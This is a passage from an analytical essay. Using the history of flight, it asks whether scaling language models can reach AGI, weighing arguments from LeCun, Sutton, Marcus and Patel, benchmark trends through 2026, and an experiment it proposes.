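The most important difference between the two cases is that anyone can see whether a machine is flying, while there is no agreed test for general intelligence. In Dresden Codak's satire *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010), learned birds define true flight as powered, feathered movement through the air by flapping wings, and conclude that artificial flight is little more than fantasy. The joke works because readers already know that aeroplanes fly. A critic who says that a language model isn't intelligent because it lacks some feature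 of the human mind resembles those birds only if the feature is as irrelevant to intelligence as feathers are to flight. The critic disputes that the feature is irrelevant, and the satire can't show that it is.

The criteria for flight were not entirely clear at first. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader's steam-powered *Éole* left the ground and travelled about 50 metres, very low and without proper control. Orville Wright's description of the first flight in 1903 reads almost like a legal definition. He wrote that the machine had carried a man, risen by its own power, flown forward without losing speed, and landed at a point as high as the one it had started from. Even so, the Smithsonian for years described Langley's machine as the first aeroplane capable of carrying a person in flight, and withdrew its claims only in 1942.

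Aeroplanes improved so quickly that such disputes stopped mattering to anyone who wanted to use one. In October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles without landing, which counted as flight under any reasonable definition. Something similar could happen with AGI. If a machine could learn anything as quickly as people, do nearly every job without supervision and produce new scientific theories, people who now defend different definitions would mostly agree that it was AGI. The lack of a test matters most for borderline systems like those of 2026.

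But AGI is harder to recognise than flight. Someone who has watched an aeroplane take off, turn and land has seen most of what flying involves. No demonstration can show generality in the same way, because generality includes tasks that nobody has yet tried. People also wanted roughly the same thing from aeroplanes, which was transport, but they want different things from AGI.

Hayes and Ford would rather not look for a criterion. They want AI to produce machines that see, plan or communicate in ways people find useful, and they expect science to change what counts as "cognitive", much as physics changed the meaning of "energy". This is good advice for an engineer building a translation program, who can check the translations, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a system is AGI.

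The flight analogy has the same difficulty, because a machine is proof that intelligence doesn't require a brain-like mechanism only for people who agree that the machine is intelligent. People who accept Chen and colleagues' case can point to today's language models and don't need the analogy. By Hassabis's definition, no such machine exists yet, and the history of flight shows only that an intelligent machine unlike a brain might be possible.

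## The flight analogy turned against scaling

Critics of scaling draw a different lesson from the history of flight. They accept that a flying machine need not flap its wings, but they point out that a bigger aeroplane is still an aeroplane, and they expect a bigger language model to fall short of AGI. Some stress things birds can do that aeroplanes cannot. Others point to places no aeroplane can reach, to the fuel aeroplanes burn, or to the lack of a measure of general intelligence like the one engineers had for lift. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

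### What a bigger aeroplane still cannot do

An airliner carries hundreds of people across an ocean, but it can't land on a branch, find its own food or heal a damaged wing. The BIRD Lab at the University of California, Davis, which studies bird flight partly to help aircraft designers, says that "many desirable characteristics of bird flight still elude current aircraft design". Enlarging an airliner doesn't add any of these abilities, and it makes perching harder, because a larger machine of the same shape has to fly faster to stay up. By analogy, scaling might make language models better at what they already do, such as answering questions, without giving them abilities they lack, such as learning a job over several months.

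A new design can sometimes provide an ability that aeroplanes lack. sUAS News' *A flapping robot swims and flies like a diving bird* (2026) describes a robot built by engineers at EPFL, a Swiss university, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It weighs less than 300 grams and flaps its wings both to swim underwater and to rise from the water into the air. The engineers tested different wing and tail sizes in a tank and a lake to find combinations that worked. The robot supports the critics' view that some abilities require a new kind of machine, but it also shows that engineers can sometimes build one.

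The writer Alexey Guzey parodied the argument from missing abilities in 2022. His narrator is unimpressed by "artificial flight" because no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can. Planes can't even match a cuckoo chick, which pushes its rivals' eggs out of the nest. The narrator therefore expects most "bird jobs", such as carrying messages and hunting, to be safe for the foreseeable future, and can't see how flying machines would change war, business or travel. (Guzey warns that GPT-3 wrote parts of the essay, so some of its facts may be false.)

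The parody works because aeroplanes transformed war and travel without acquiring these abilities. Nobody built an aeroplane that could catch goats, because nobody needed one. Similarly, a language model could transform office work while failing at things a child finds easy.

Whether the missing abilities matter depends on the definition. Suppose engineers had aimed for "artificial general flight". Aeroplanes achieved it within a few decades of 1903 if it meant carrying people and goods further and faster than any animal can, but no machine has achieved it yet if it meant doing everything that any bird can do in the air.

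Definitions of AGI differ in the same way. Nadella's test, economic growth of about 10% a year, is about effects, and a system with large gaps in its abilities might pass it. Hassabis requires every human cognitive ability, so a system with one lasting gap fails. Under OpenAI's charter, a gap matters if most paid work needs the missing ability, or if people have to fill it so often that the system is no longer "highly autonomous". Aeroplanes would do badly on autonomy, since pilots, mechanics and refuelling crews do for them what birds do for themselves. Guzey has a good answer to people who think AI won't matter much because it lacks some human abilities, but not to people who define AGI as the full range of human abilities.

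Critics also have to show that scaling leaves the gap unchanged. Making an aeroplane bigger clearly brings it no closer to perching, but language models have gained abilities as they grew. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, a version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version, with 175 billion, got about 80%. The critics would have good evidence if scores on some ability stayed flat across a series of models that differed only in scale. Long-term memory storage is a candidate, because Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for it, but those are only two models, and they differed in more than size.

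### No amount of fuel

A missing ability might not matter much, but a ceiling below human level would rule out AGI under nearly every definition. *Will scaling work?* (2023), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic complains that language models reason poorly even after training on as much data as a person would see in 20,000 years. He suggests that two billion years' worth may not be enough either, since "no amount of jet fuel" will get an aeroplane to the Moon.

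The Skeptic is right about aeroplanes, and physicists understand why. A wing's lift is proportional to the density of the air. At 12 kilometres up, the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so a wing at the same angle has to move twice as fast to produce the same lift. In space there is practically no air, so no speed is high enough. Jet engines also need oxygen from the air to burn their fuel. The altitude record for a jet, which a modified MiG-25 set in 1977, is 37,650 metres, about one ten-thousandth of the distance to the Moon. Extra fuel doesn't solve either problem, but a rocket solves both because it carries its own oxygen and doesn't need wings.

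The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, used climbing a tree as his analogy instead of flight. Someone climbing a tree gets a little closer to the Moon with every branch but can't reach it that way. Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the mistake of assuming, after early success, that the remaining steps will be more of the same.

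Patel's Believer replies that a hard ceiling on language models should have appeared before they developed common sense and some ability to reason. He sees no reason to expect a limit between mediocre and advanced reasoning. He also cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain enlarged to that size. Chimpanzees make embarrassing mistakes too, he says, but that doesn't prove that primate brains had reached a limit.

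The comparison with primates is the stronger half of this reply, because it is a real case in which a larger version of an existing design came with a dramatic gain in ability. The difference was not purely a matter of scale, though, since human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in more than size, and only humans have language to pass on what they learn. The argument from steady progress is weaker, because steady progress can still reach a ceiling later, as with aeroplane altitude records, which rose for about seventy years without aeroplanes getting close to the Moon.

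Dreyfus's own record shows how hard it is to tell partway through whether an approach will fail. In 1972 he wrote that chess programs seemed to have stopped improving, as one would expect given the limits of digital computers. Twenty-five years later Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion. It relied on chess knowledge that experts had built in, but a large part of its success came from its speed of around 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus also wrote about machine translation, on which five American government agencies had spent about $20 million in ten years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary for it, thought the outlook was grim. Researchers eventually produced good translation programs, but with neural networks rather than larger dictionaries and more rules.

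So Dreyfus was wrong to doubt that computers would master chess and largely right about the methods then used for translation. His comparison with the tree applied equally well to both in 1972, so nobody could have used it to tell which doubt was justified. Patel was undecided, giving a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

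### What a demonstrated limit looks like

Aviation also has a calculable limit, based on the square-cube law, which Galileo described in 1638. If every length of an object doubles, its surface area becomes four times as large (2²) and its volume eight times as large (2³). If the materials stay the same, its weight also rises eightfold.

To fly level, an aeroplane needs lift equal to its weight, W. Setting L = W in the lift equation from the history of the Wrights' experiments, L = ½ρv²SC, and solving for the speed gives

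v = √(2W / ρSC)

Doubling every length multiplies the weight W by 8 and the wing area S by 4. The air density ρ doesn't change, and the wing keeps its shape and angle, so the lift coefficient C stays roughly the same. The required speed therefore rises by a factor of √(8/4) = √2, or about 41%.

| | Wright Flyer | Every length doubled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, with an equally enlarged pilot | 340 kg | 2,720 kg | 8 times |
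| Wing area | 47 m² | 188 m² | 4 times |
| Weight per square metre of wing | 7.2 kg | 14.5 kg | 2 times |
| Speed needed to stay up | 15 m/s | 21 m/s | 1.41 times |
| Power needed to keep that speed | | | 11.3 times |

The power rises most because air resistance grows in proportion to weight, and power is resistance multiplied by speed (8 × 1.41 = 11.3). If the engine also becomes eight times as heavy, each kilogram has to deliver 41% more power. Every further doubling requires another 41%. Muscle doesn't become that much more powerful per kilogram as an animal grows, so at some size a bird can no longer stay up by flapping. Birds carry at most about 25 kilograms per square metre of wing.

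This limit applies to a particular design, however, not to flying machines in general. Large airliners carry several hundred kilograms per square metre of wing because jet engines let them fly fast enough to support that weight. Engineers also change an aircraft's shape as they make it larger. A Boeing 737 enlarged to the size of an Airbus A380 would have wings too small for its weight, so the A380 has larger wings in proportion to its body.

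A comparable result for transformers would be a formula, based on how they work, that predicts which ability stops improving and at what size. The scaling law for loss contains a floor, E, but a perfect predictor of text would have the same floor, so E doesn't show that transformers are worse than any other design. The falling returns in the same formula mean that each further improvement takes more resources, but they don't set a maximum. They would become a practical ceiling only if a resource such as data, money or electricity ran out.

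William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a restricted kind of computation if it has to answer in a single pass. For example, it might be asked to work out where five cups end up after a list of swaps. If a widely believed mathematical conjecture is true, no such transformer can do this correctly for lists of every length. Adding layers only lets it handle longer lists.

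The model can avoid this problem by writing down the order of the cups after each swap, which makes every step easy. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, and today's reasoning models work that way. As with the 737, a change in method got round a real limit. There is no known proof that a transformer that can write out its working must stay below human level. That doesn't prove it can reach human level, but anyone who is confident that it can't needs another reason.

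### Learning from less data

The argument from efficiency has the most money behind it. Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector started Flapping Airplanes, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, in late 2025. It had 11 people when it raised $180 million in January 2026 (TBPN Digest, *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI*, 2026). It raised another $1 billion in October, when it still had no product (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026).

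Investors in Flapping Airplanes present the company as an alternative to scaling. Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, explains in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that the name refers to "a more biological notion of machine intelligence". Cahn argues that developers have run out of Internet text, and that data now limits scaling more than computation does. GV, which belongs to Google's parent company, complains in *Better Wings* of a "scale orthodoxy" and praises the founders for building "a different airframe". GV also notes that firms which backed the established AI laboratories are backing this one. Investors who fund both approaches are hedging, so their investment is poor evidence that scaling will fail.

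Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar case without the flight analogy. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that his company, Core Automation, wants to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. He considers continuous learning essential for AGI.

The lab's estimates of how much more data-efficient people are than today's models vary widely. The Decoder reports its estimate as 100,000 to 1,000,000 times, while TBPN Digest reports Smith saying "thousands of times" for learning new tasks. The startups.gallery directory entry *Flapping Airplanes* puts a person's reading and listening at no more than a few billion tokens by adulthood. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If a person takes in 3 billion tokens, the ratio is 5,000. For the ratio to reach even 100,000, the person would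 have to take in only 150 million. None of these figures includes what people learn by looking and touching, or what evolution built into the brain, which Chollet's formula would count as prior knowledge.

Even the smallest ratio is large, but needing less data is a different aim from reaching AGI. A model could learn bookkeeping from a hundred examples and remain a mediocre bookkeeper, while another could need the whole Internet but learn to do every job. The lab's business case doesn't depend on AGI either. Stanciuc quotes Asher Spector's thesis that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply", and Spector plans to sell technology that makes AI cheaper for other companies. That could be an excellent business even if scaling alone produced AGI. Sequoia's *Flapping Airplanes* describes the lab's purpose as "solving the data efficiency problem", whereas Cahn calls it an "AGI lab".

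Data-efficient models may not be cheap to run. According to TBPN Digest, Smith suspects they could be larger than today's, because the brain seems to do more computation per word than current models do.

A glider's efficiency determines whether it reaches an airfield only if the airfield is far enough away. Its lift-to-drag ratio equals the number of metres it travels forward for each metre it sinks in still air. Released at 1,000 metres, a glider with a ratio of 10 covers 10 kilometres, and one with a ratio of 50 covers 50 kilometres. Both can reach an airfield 8 kilometres away, though the more efficient glider loses less height on the way, but only the more efficient one can reach an airfield 30 kilometres away. Similarly, data efficiency is essential only if the data would otherwise run out before a model reached the required level.

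Patel's Skeptic tries to show that it would. He starts from an estimate that training a model good enough to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ arithmetic operations. Two rules of thumb then give the amount of data that training would require.

- Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.
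- Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20.

Together they give C = 0.3D². If C is 10³⁵, D is about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which the Skeptic reckons is 100,000 times more data than developers have. If Core Automation succeeded in cutting the requirement by a factor of 100, developers would still need 1,000 times more data than they have. If Flapping Airplanes matched its lower estimate of human efficiency, the shortfall would disappear.

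The weak point is the 10³⁵ estimate, which is based on how closely a model must imitate human text for a whole paper it writes to look just like a person's. A model might write good papers well before it can imitate people that closely. The estimate also assumes training on text alone and leaves out reinforcement learning. The Skeptic doubted in 2023 that reinforcement learning could add new abilities, and the argument from efficiency now depends heavily on whether he was right.

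Some kinds of work provide few examples to learn from, however large the Internet is. TBPN Digest mentions robotics, scientific discovery and trading as fields where the lab sees demand. A robot that has to break a thousand cups before it learns to wash one isn't useful in a kitchen, and training on text written by people may not help it much. To show that AGI requires efficiency, critics would need to identify work of this kind that the chosen definition requires, and show that training on other tasks doesn't transfer to it.

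### Tables before theory

The Wrights could also put a small wing in a wind tunnel, measure its lift and calculate whether a full-sized wing would hold up an aeroplane. AI researchers have no measurement of a small model that would let them calculate whether a larger one will be generally intelligent. On this argument, developers who scale up language models don't know which quantity has to increase, or by how much.

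The usual reply is that inventors often succeed before anyone has a theory. Patel's Believer points out that a full understanding of thermodynamics came about a century after the steam engine. Similarly, Lilienthal and the Wrights worked from tables of measurements, and the Wrights flew without using the mathematical theory of lift that Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski developed between 1902 and 1906.

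This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete theory of intelligence first, but the early engineers did know what to measure. When James Watt repaired a model steam engine at the University of Glasgow in the 1760s, he noticed that it wasted far more heat than full-sized engines did, because a small cylinder has more surface for its volume (the square-cube law). Watt had no theory of thermodynamics, but he could compare the steam an engine used with the work it did. The Wrights also knew how much lift their aeroplane needed.

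AI developers have something like a wind tunnel for loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But no one knows what loss would correspond to AGI, or whether any would. Patel's Skeptic observes that models already beat people at predicting the next word, so skill at that task can't be what separates them from people. His Believer answers that scores on standard tests rise too, and the Skeptic replies that many of the questions only test memory. Researchers still lack a measurement on small models that predicts how well a larger one will do unfamiliar work. If they had one, they could do without a theory, as the Wrights did.

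A satirical story in three parts makes the same complaint, with birds as the machine. In Mind Matters' *Have the Superbirds Arrived?*, Erik Larson imagines a Dr Avian who trains thousands of birds to build birdhouses together, although no bird knows the design. When unfamiliar designs appear, he announces an "Avian Scaling Hypothesis" that a flock will learn to reason if he keeps adding birds. Larson is mocking the belief that enough simple parts will produce understanding, when nobody has explained how they would.

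Larson is right that adding parts isn't enough. Ten thousand pigeons have no equivalent of the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters after every error. But the story also makes it seem absurd that parts without understanding could together produce a mind. Most scientists think brain cells do exactly that, though no single cell understands anything, so the same objection would apply to brains. Mind Matters is published by the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design and where Larson is a fellow. The page asks for donations in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". This background explains why the story takes for granted that minds need something more than parts working together, though Larson's objection to unexplained emergence doesn't depend on that assumption.

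### What flight can show by itself

Patel's Skeptic and Kokotajlo draw opposite conclusions from accurate facts about aeroplanes because they compare AGI with different things. Kokotajlo compares it with getting off the ground, which inventors managed soon after engines became powerful enough. The Skeptic compares it with reaching the Moon, which no aeroplane engine can do. Nothing about aeroplanes shows which comparison is right, and AGI could equally be like reaching Australia in an aeroplane that is low on fuel, in which case the crew needs more fuel.

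Without separate evidence, the history of flight can only show that some general rules are false. Altitude records are a counterexample to the rule that a machine which keeps improving will eventually reach any goal. The effect of aeroplanes on war and travel is a counterexample to the rule that a machine must match an animal's abilities before it can change the world. Supporters of scaling who rely on the first rule are mistaken, as are sceptics who rely on the second. But correcting them doesn't make AGI from scaling any more or less likely than the evidence about language models suggests.

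## What the evidence says about scaling alone

In a survey of researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Some press accounts narrowed the question. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* put language models in its headline, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described a question about whether neural networks alone would be enough. "Current AI approaches" covers more than either, but "scaling up" excludes methods that nobody has invented yet. A researcher who expected one new method to produce AGI within five years could therefore have answered "very unlikely", so the 76% may include people who don't believe AGI is far off.

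AAAI's survey received 475 responses, 67% of them from people working mainly in academia and 19% from corporate researchers. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% who doubted that scaling would be enough may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. If 55% answered the AGI questions, about 200 people expressed that doubt. AAAI published the results in March 2025, before GPT-5 and before most of the progress on the hardest tests.

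### Why the sceptics expect scaling to fall short

Yann LeCun objects that language models lack a good model of the physical world. Text leaves out much of what people learn by watching and handling things. He thinks training on video helps only partly if the system has to predict every pixel. When a glass slides towards the edge of a table, it is useful to predict that it will fall and probably break, but the shape of each splinter is unpredictable and rarely matters.

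Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One part compresses what the system observes into a list of numbers that keeps the gist and drops the detail. Another part predicts the list for what comes next, and training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the real one. If the prediction also accounts for an action, a robot can compare the likely results of several actions before it moves. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before on command. This is good evidence that the method works for short physical tasks, but it doesn't show that language models can't acquire the same knowledge in another way.

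Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models don't learn from experience while people use them. In his view, next-word training teaches a model what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a system without a goal has no standard for judging whether its actions are right. Reinforcement learning gives language models such a standard, which answers part of the objection. But developers normally do this training before release, on tasks they have chosen, so the model's parameters don't change when a user corrects it.

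Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. In one of his examples, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it returns 1110. The network adjusts the connections for each digit separately, and the last digit was never 1 in training. A person would infer the rule "copy the number" and answer 1111.

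Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the rush to larger networks in 2012. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he now calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but would probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours.

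### The case for scaling

Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and found the same sequence in each. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. Then general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, overtook those programs.

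Sutton's doubts about language models are consistent with his essay, which supports choosing methods that keep improving with more computation. Language models are only one candidate. They use enormous amounts of computation, as he recommends, but they also depend on knowledge that people have already written down. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of his lesson.

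Gwern's conjecture that training on large, varied data favours general procedures over memorised answers is a more direct reply to Marcus. One of Gwern's examples is CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. The copying network might similarly have learned to copy if its training had included odd numbers.

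This shows that more varied data can fix a failure to generalise, but Marcus can reply that the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. It is not yet known whether training can become varied enough to cover whatever people will ask of an AGI. The answer depends partly on the jobs themselves, because some resemble each other much more than others do.

### The record since 2025

On several difficult tests, the best score has risen from almost nothing to almost full marks since AAAI's survey.

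| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch started with 50 problems and later published a corrected set of 43. The revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have meant only about 9% on the sound ones, so the errors can explain only a small part of the rise.

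The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so that Epoch can compare models that took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark roughly follows

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

- P is the predicted score, between 0 and 1.
- C is the model's overall capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, then rescales capability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale. The highest capability score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of levelling off by September 2026.

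This is strong evidence against Marcus's claim that the gains have begun to fade, but it doesn't show how close any model is to AGI. No score on the index corresponds to AGI, and like any average, the index can hide a lasting weakness. Benchmarks also soon stop distinguishing between the best models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

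### Why better scores don't show that scaling was enough

Between 2025 and 2026, developers changed much more than the size of their models. They added reinforcement learning on more kinds of tasks, let models do more computation before answering, and gave them better tools and harnesses. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model with different harnesses, which shows how much a harness alone can matter.

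Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. GPT-5 still did much better on difficult tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.5 scored about 71% and GPT-5 about 86%. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found it could use its computation better by doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, so the finding doesn't imply that size had stopped mattering.

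The Chinese company DeepSeek published a more direct comparison in January 2025. It took a network that had learned to predict text, trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The network's architecture and number of parameters stayed the same throughout.

| Version of DeepSeek's model | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
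| After next-word training | 15.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.0% |
| The same, taking the most common of 64 answers | 86.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 55 points, and extra computation at answer time added 16 more. The first gain also includes some answer-time computation, because the model learned to write out longer working. Someone who saw only the first and last scores might have attributed the improvement to a larger network.

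Size still mattered. When DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning on a network with 32 billion parameters, instead of the original 671 billion, the smaller network scored 47.0%. It came from another company and had different initial training, so this isn't a clean test of size. The result does fit Greg Brockman's view that better initial training makes the later stages more productive. If he is right, nobody can neatly divide the credit between size and method, because the method's benefit depends on the model's size.

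Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that models trained with it did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original models solved more problems when each had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers at Nvidia then found that much longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. The two results are compatible if short training mainly selects among existing abilities and longer training can extend them.

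Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. He now says it did not bring AGI, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Tworek knows the method well, but he runs a company that is looking for a replacement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has the opposite commercial interest. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as saying that OpenAI has "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI." OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, partly to save computing power for its main models. The company was therefore willing to act on Brockman's belief, but his claim is a forecast and can't yet be a definitive answer.

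Developers never tested the version of "scaling alone" that starts from GPT-3 to its limit, because they changed the method when they found something that worked better. The version that starts from the systems of 2026 includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so the recent gains are some evidence for it. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) accepts that scaling works but expects its returns to shrink, and recommends systems of cooperating agents instead of one ever-larger model. Even that might count as scaling under the second version, since developers already use such systems.

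### Three remaining weaknesses

In some fields, AI still needs far more data than people do to learn a skill. Transformer compares the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of a learner with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, the learner would have driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 130,000 times as far. This ratio overstates the gap, because the learner has also spent years seeing and moving, and because Waymo's total includes miles driven after its cars were good enough to carry passengers. But no plausible correction would bring the ratio close to one.

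Waymo's system isn't a language model, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about scaling language models. It is better evidence that learning from experience doesn't guarantee learning quickly, and Sutton's proposal requires both.

Learning after deployment is difficult because a neural network stores many skills in the same parameters. Training it only on a new task can damage its existing skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can mix in old examples to limit the damage, but this is slow and costly when thousands of customers each want the model to learn something different. Developers also test a particular version for safety, and those tests would be less informative about a model that kept changing.

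A model can avoid this by keeping written notes, and larger models can make better use of them. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferred invoice format. They may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Even excellent notes on violin playing don't make a novice a good violinist. If most paid work depends mainly on facts and explicit instructions, scaling existing models could be enough to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it would be much less likely to satisfy Chollet or Sutton.

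Reliability matters most in long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model needs roughly a tenth of the error rate to have the same chance of success at a task ten times as long. Scaling would have to keep reducing errors at that pace, or models would have to get better at noticing and correcting them. Programmers often make mistakes but still finish long projects because they test their work. Models can test their work too, but this is harder in areas such as business strategy, where it may take a year to learn that a decision was wrong.

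### Altman's bet on another architecture

Sam Altman appeared to side with the sceptics in early 2026. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes him: "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017, read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. Marcus took Altman's remarks as an admission that AGI requires something beyond scaling.

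The context doesn't support that reading. Altman was asked which undervalued area of AI today resembled OpenAI in 2016, and he was suggesting where a researcher might look for a breakthrough. He added that models had finally become smart enough to help find it. In the same talk he predicted that students then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI. He may have thought that a new architecture would arrive first, but he didn't say that AGI depended on one. Someone can believe that a much better architecture exists and still expect the current one to reach AGI.

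In other remarks at Stanford, Altman rejected the sceptical view, saying that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided to me", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He accepted that models of the physical world matter for robotics, and that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgement. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he predicted at an Amazon conference in December that progress would accelerate again in 2027. Altman profits from confidence in OpenAI's approach, so his optimism is weak evidence that scaling will be enough, but it would be wrong to cite him as having conceded that it won't be.

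### An experiment that could separate the two claims

A fair test of scaling alone would increase size while keeping the method fixed. It could have five stages.

1. The researchers choose a definition of AGI and an ability it requires, such as learning an unfamiliar office job over several weeks.
2. They fix a complete recipe, including the architecture, the mix of data, the reinforcement learning, the computation allowed per answer and the harness.
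3. They train a series of models with that recipe, each with ten times the computation of the last, increasing parameters and data in proportion.
4. They train a second series with the same amounts of computation but one new method, such as a way to update parameters during use.
5. They test both series on tasks written after training ended, and publish a prediction for the largest models before testing them.

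The new method could do better in both invented cases below, but the implications differ. The figures are the percentage of jobs each model learns.

| Training computation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: fixed recipe | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Case A: with the new method | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Case B: fixed recipe | 20% | 27% | 29% | 30% |
| Case B: with the new method | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% |

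In case A, the new method improves results as much as a tenfold increase in computation would. It saves a great deal of money, but the fixed recipe would also reach 60% if its trend continued for one more step. In case B, the fixed recipe is levelling off near 30%, and more computation of the same kind doesn't seem to help. If AGI required 60%, case A would favour scaling alone and case B would favour scaling plus new methods.

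Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a comparison like this in 2020, training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and measuring their loss. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but stopped improving fewer than 100 tokens into the passage, while the transformers kept making use of the earlier text. Larger LSTMs didn't close the gap. The sceptics need a similar result that shows transformers levelling off on an ability that AGI requires, and ideally another design that keeps improving.

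A flat line among small models wouldn't be enough, since GPT-3 became good at three-digit addition only at its full size. The series would therefore have to include models close to the largest that anyone can train, which only a few companies could afford. These companies already compare methods on smaller models before a large training run, but they publish few of the results. University researchers could run a cheaper version with openly available models, using one reinforcement-learning procedure on several sizes from the same family. This would show whether larger models gain more from the same training, though not what happens at the largest scale.

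## How the definition changes the forecast

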